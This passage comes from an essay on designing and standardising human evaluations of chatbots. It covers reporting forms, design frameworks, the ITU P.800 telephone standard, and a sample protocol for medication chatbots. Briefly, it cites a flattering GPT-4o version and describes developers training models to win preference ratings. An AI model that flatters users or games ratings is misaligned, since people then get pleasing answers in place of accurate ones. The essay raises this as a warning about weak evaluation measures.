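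Researchers complete the fourth section once for each criterion. They classify the criterion, give its standard name from a list such as QCET, and copy word for word the name, definition and question that raters saw. They also describe the scale, how they turned the responses into results, and how well raters agreed. Version 3.0 adds questions about how well each rater agreed with their own earlier ratings. In the last section, researchers state which ethics committee approved the study, whether it involved personal or sensitive data, and whether anyone assessed its likely impact.

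Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form once the design is final but before the study starts, and publishing it as a preregistration. Researchers can then update it if, for example, two raters drop out. Belz and Thomson acknowledge that the form takes time, especially on first use, but argue that the gain in rigour far outweighs this.

HEDS standardises how researchers describe a study but leaves the design almost entirely to them. It accepts "no definition given" and "None" as answers, so a researcher who had three friends rate the "quality" of some chatbot responses from 1 to 5, with no instructions, could complete every question. The completed form would still show readers how weak the study was.

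A good record can also explain why two studies disagree, but it doesn't make their results comparable. If one team asked pharmacists to rate accuracy and another asked patients, their datasheets would show the difference, but nobody could convert one set of scores into the other. Under a standard protocol, both teams would have put the same questions to the same kind of rater. After working with the 116 papers, the ReproHum team called for both detailed records and much more standardisation.

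### Two guides to designing a study

Design frameworks list the decisions researchers need to make but, unlike a fixed protocol, leave the choices to them. ConSiDERS, from Elangovan and colleagues, is a checklist of 35 questions in six groups: consistency, scoring criteria, differentiating, user experience, responsible and scalability.

Many of the questions are about the quality of the ratings. Can experts follow the guidelines independently and still agree? Do raters have to pass an exam? Does the task need new raters, because people who already know how to do something can't judge whether instructions for it are clear?

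The guidelines themselves need testing. Elangovan and colleagues borrow an example from earlier research, in which even "Is there a dog in this image?" raises questions about toy dogs, wolves and dogs that are half out of the picture. To resolve such questions, some raters first look for ambiguous cases. The researchers then decide how to label a few of them and add those examples to the instructions for the main study.

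"Differentiating" means choosing test questions that can separate the models. If every question concerns an ordinary once-a-day tablet, two good chatbots may both score close to 100%, and the study won't show that one of them gives bad advice about insulin. Very hard questions can also hide differences, because every model fails them.

STEP-V, from *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, starts earlier, by determining how much evidence a decision needs. Its letters stand for stakes, task type, evaluator availability, purpose and volume. In one example, a chatbot for medical advice, the stakes are high, the answers are open-ended and qualified raters are scarce, so STEP-V recommends that clinicians score the answers against a rubric before release. Automated judges can help sort the answers but shouldn't make the final judgment. Under STEP-V, a consumer writing assistant needs only users'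 preferences, automated judges and an occasional audit.

When experts are scarce, the review suggests having them label perhaps 50 to 100 answers, then using those labels to correct a larger set of cheaper ratings. This can work for common errors, though if experts find mistakes in ten of 100 answers, the margin of error on that 10% is about six percentage points. A set of that size would reveal little about a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 500 answers.

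STEP-V helps choose the raters and ConSiDERS helps get good work from them, so the two frameworks fit together quite well. Neither settles which criterion matters, and STEP-V lists a poorly specified criterion among the failures it can't fix. So two careful teams could follow both frameworks and still produce results that nobody can compare.

Neither paper reports a test of its framework. ConSiDERS comes from a position paper, and the STEP-V review describes its framework as conceptual and in need of validation. Much of their advice, such as shuffling the order of answers, has support from elsewhere, but that doesn't show whether following either framework as a whole produces better studies. This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask 40 teams to plan the same study, give half of them a framework, run all the plans and see which half's results agreed better with those of a large,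 careful study.

### How telephone engineers did it

Telephone companies also need people's opinions of transmission quality, which instruments measure imperfectly, and they have had a common method for decades. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations body that sets telecommunications standards, published *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* in 1996. Engineers call it P.800, and it is still in force.

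In the best-known P.800 test, people listen to short recordings of speech and score each one. Fora Soft, a software company, lists the five levels as excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) and bad (1). The average over many listeners and recordings is the mean opinion score.

The standard covers more than the scale. ITU's 1993 edition has annexes on the source recordings, the choice of telephone connections to test, the design of the experiment and the procedure for listeners. It deals separately with tests in which two people converse, including the task they should discuss, and with tests in which listeners judge how much worse a recording is than a reference. The 1996 edition added a method for comparing recordings.

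Because the protocol already settles so much, a test can be routine. FORCE Technology, a testing company, offers P.800 tests with 32 untrained listeners and says it can deliver results in two to three working days.

Regulators can also refer to the standard. Viasat's *Response to Commission Staff Second Request for Information* (2019) tells Kentucky's utility regulator that the satellite company tested its internet telephone service with P.800's conversation test. The subscribers' average score was above the minimum that the Federal Communications Commission required. But Viasat's own employees had made the calls, and they had tested the company's existing service instead of the one that would receive federal support, though Viasat maintained that the results would be similar. The regulator could ask about a known method, but using P.800 didn't make the test independent or ensure that it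 covered the right service.

ITU has a separate standard for the terminology of mean opinion scores, so that readers can tell whether a score refers to listening, talking or conversation, and whether it came from people or from a calculation (ITU, 2016). ITU also has different methods for different purposes. One standard covers small flaws in high-quality audio (ITU, 2015), and another covers audio of intermediate quality (ITU, 2015). *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (ITU, 2021) covers tests in which people listen at home on their own devices. It replaced a three-year-old version, and ITU presents it as a complement to laboratory tests.

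### Why text is harder

An engineer who sends one recording through two telephone systems knows that the same speech should come out of both. Two chatbots given the same question produce different texts, and there may be no ideal answer to compare them with. Nearly anyone can hear whether a voice is clear, but most people don't know whether they should take a missed tablet. The user's purpose also matters more with chatbots than with telephones. A clear line is good for almost any call, while a long explanation may suit a student but annoy someone with two hours to decide about a dose.

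P.800 has included conversation tests from the start, so the back-and-forth of conversation is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The main difficulty is that the quality of a text depends on what it says. A mean opinion score for a telephone call does not measure whether the speaker was telling the truth. Criteria such as clarity, which ordinary readers can judge from the text alone, would therefore be the easiest to standardise, while accuracy would need a different standard for each subject.

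Researchers who evaluate language models do not yet follow anything like P.800. Mei and colleagues write that human evaluation still lacks proper standardisation. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, also treats reporting standards as still to be developed. Neither paper rules out relevant work at a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But if researchers were using a common method, the designs that Mei and colleagues found would vary less.

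### Arguments for and against a standard

Comparability is the most obvious benefit. A hospital that reads two studies of medical chatbots can't tell whether the higher-scoring chatbot is better or just had more lenient raters. A shared protocol would remove some reasons for the difference, but not all of them. When Braun repeated the study of reading questions for children, scores fell even though the texts and the scale were the same.

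One of the audio standards offers a partial solution. Its method, MUSHRA, includes a hidden reference and an "anchor" among the recordings that people rate. Studies of chatbots could likewise mix in a shared set of answers of known quality. If a panel scored those answers half a point lower than other panels had, readers would know it was strict. The shared answers would have to change regularly to stay out of the models' training data.

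A standard could also save money, because small teams wouldn't have to design a scale, write instructions and choose a statistical test for every study. Pharmacists would still cost the same, though, and a standard that required them could make some studies unaffordable. Mei and colleagues accept that a team revising a model quickly may reasonably put speed before thorough reporting, provided it says so. Reporting alone takes little effort. Their model paragraph describes a study with 37 questions and five coders in about 160 words.

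Another argument for a common standard is accountability. Dhar and colleagues argue that shared reporting requirements would help regulators check developers' claims. They also argue that developers should provide a way to challenge those claims and name the team that must respond. The Viasat case suggests that regulators would also need to ask who ran the test and on which version of the product.

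Studies do have different purposes, as the objection says, but that is mainly an argument against having only one standard, and the audio engineers wrote several.

Rapid change is a bigger problem. P.800 has lasted 30 years partly because people still want much the same thing from a telephone call. A 2015 standard for computer-written text would probably have centred on fluency, which no longer separates good models well. The translation researchers at WMT have changed their method several times. Their approach may be more realistic, because everyone in a given year uses the same protocol and the organisers can replace it when it stops working.

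The worst risk is that a standard entrenches a poor measure. If a standards body had chosen "Which answer do you prefer?" in 2024, because the question costs little to ask and gives stable results, developers would have trained models to win, and regulators might have accepted the wins as evidence of quality. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025 could have been certified. Repeating the studies wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since every laboratory would have asked the same wrong question. A standards body should therefore want evidence that a measure predicts something people care about, such as correct decisions, before requiring its use.

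### A fixed core with documented departures

A middle course would fix only the parts of a protocol that make sense for almost any criterion. Researchers would:

- define each criterion and publish the exact question
- explain why the raters are able to judge it
- hide the models' names and shuffle the answers
- choose the number of people and prompts by calculation
- decide on the analysis before collecting ratings
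- publish every rating, with personal details removed

The criteria, raters and format would depend on the purpose, perhaps with a recommended choice for common cases such as medical advice. A team could depart from any part of the core if it explained why. Where possible, it would also collect some ratings using both the standard method and its own. For example, if a team wanted a seven-point scale where the standard had five points, raters could score 50 answers on each scale so that readers could see how much the change affected the ratings.

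This seems the best option for now, because it improves nearly every study without requiring agreement on what makes an answer good. But it depends on somebody checking that studies comply. Mei and colleagues point out that authors already complete conference checklists about their own work, and that reviewers rarely verify them. If journals and conferences accept any excuse for departing from the core, it will be optional in practice. They could start by checking a random tenth of submissions against the published ratings.

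### A protocol for missed doses

The protocol below follows this approach. It is for a pharmacy that wants to offer one of two chatbots, X or Y, to patients who have missed a dose.

| Decision | Protocol | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main criterion | Pharmacists answer yes or no: "If the person followed this answer, would they take the right dose at the right time?" | Patients will act on the answer, and the line between right and wrong is fairly sharp |
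| Safety | Pharmacists also answer: "Could following it cause serious harm?" A chatbot with any confirmed "yes" is out until its developer fixes it and it passes on new questions | An average would hide one dangerous answer among hundreds of good ones |
| Patients' decisions | Patients say what they would do now and when they would take their next dose. A pharmacist marks the reply | People can misread a correct answer |
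| Patients' experience | Patients rate from 1 to 5 how well the chatbot took account of how they might be feeling | Kindness matters, but a separate score stops it making up for a wrong dose |
| Questions | 360 questions in patients' own words, two on each of 180 medicines. Sixty of the medicines, such as insulin, have special rules | Easy questions alone might not separate the chatbots |
| Answer key | Two pharmacists agree on the right action from official guidance before seeing any answers | A persuasive answer can't influence the key |
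| Chatbots | Researchers record the version, settings, instructions and date, and ask each question once | Developers update chatbots often |
| Pharmacists | Six, with no ties to either developer. The same two judge both answers to a question, separately. A third settles disagreements, and the study keeps the original ratings | A strict pharmacist affects both chatbots equally |
| Presentation | Pharmacists see plain text in random order, without names, and judge at most 60 answers per sitting | Formatting, reputation and tiredness shouldn't affect accuracy |
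| Patients | 600 adults who take a daily medicine. Each talks to one chatbot, chosen at random, about a pictured tablet box and clock | They have to put the problem in their own words |
| Protection | Nobody gets a scenario about their own medicine, and everyone sees the correct advice at the end | Some of the chatbots' advice may be wrong |
| Pilot | Both groups try 20 extra questions, and the researchers rewrite anything unclear | Confusing instructions look like disagreement |
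| Analysis | The main result is the difference in the percentage of right answers, with a 95% interval from resampling medicines. If the interval includes zero, patients' decisions settle the choice by the same rule, and then price does | Nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards |
| Records | The team publishes a HEDS form before starting and all the ratings, without names, afterwards | Others can check the study or repeat it |

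With 360 questions, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference, such as 90% right against 95%. This assumes that exactly one chatbot is right on about a tenth of the questions, and allows for some similarity between questions on the same medicine. With 300 patients per chatbot, the study has about the same chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% correct decisions.

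The pharmacists have to make 1,440 judgements. At a minute each, that is 24 hours of work, or four hours per person. Reiter (2021) writes that a good evaluation can easily take tens of hours of raters' time, so this isn't excessive. He also recommends making experiments as realistic as possible and always running a pilot, because people often do things that researchers don't expect.

A team that couldn't afford the 600 patients could leave them out and record that it had done so. It could still report which chatbot gave better advice, but not whether people understood it. A company comparing two writing assistants would replace the pharmacists and the answer key, but keep the hidden names, the random order, the pilot and the analysis fixed in advance.

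Even the full study can't show that a chatbot is safe. If X gives no harmful answers to 360 questions, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.8% (roughly 3/360, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a service that answered 100,000 similar questions a year would give about 800 harmful answers, so the pharmacy would need to keep checking real conversations after launch.
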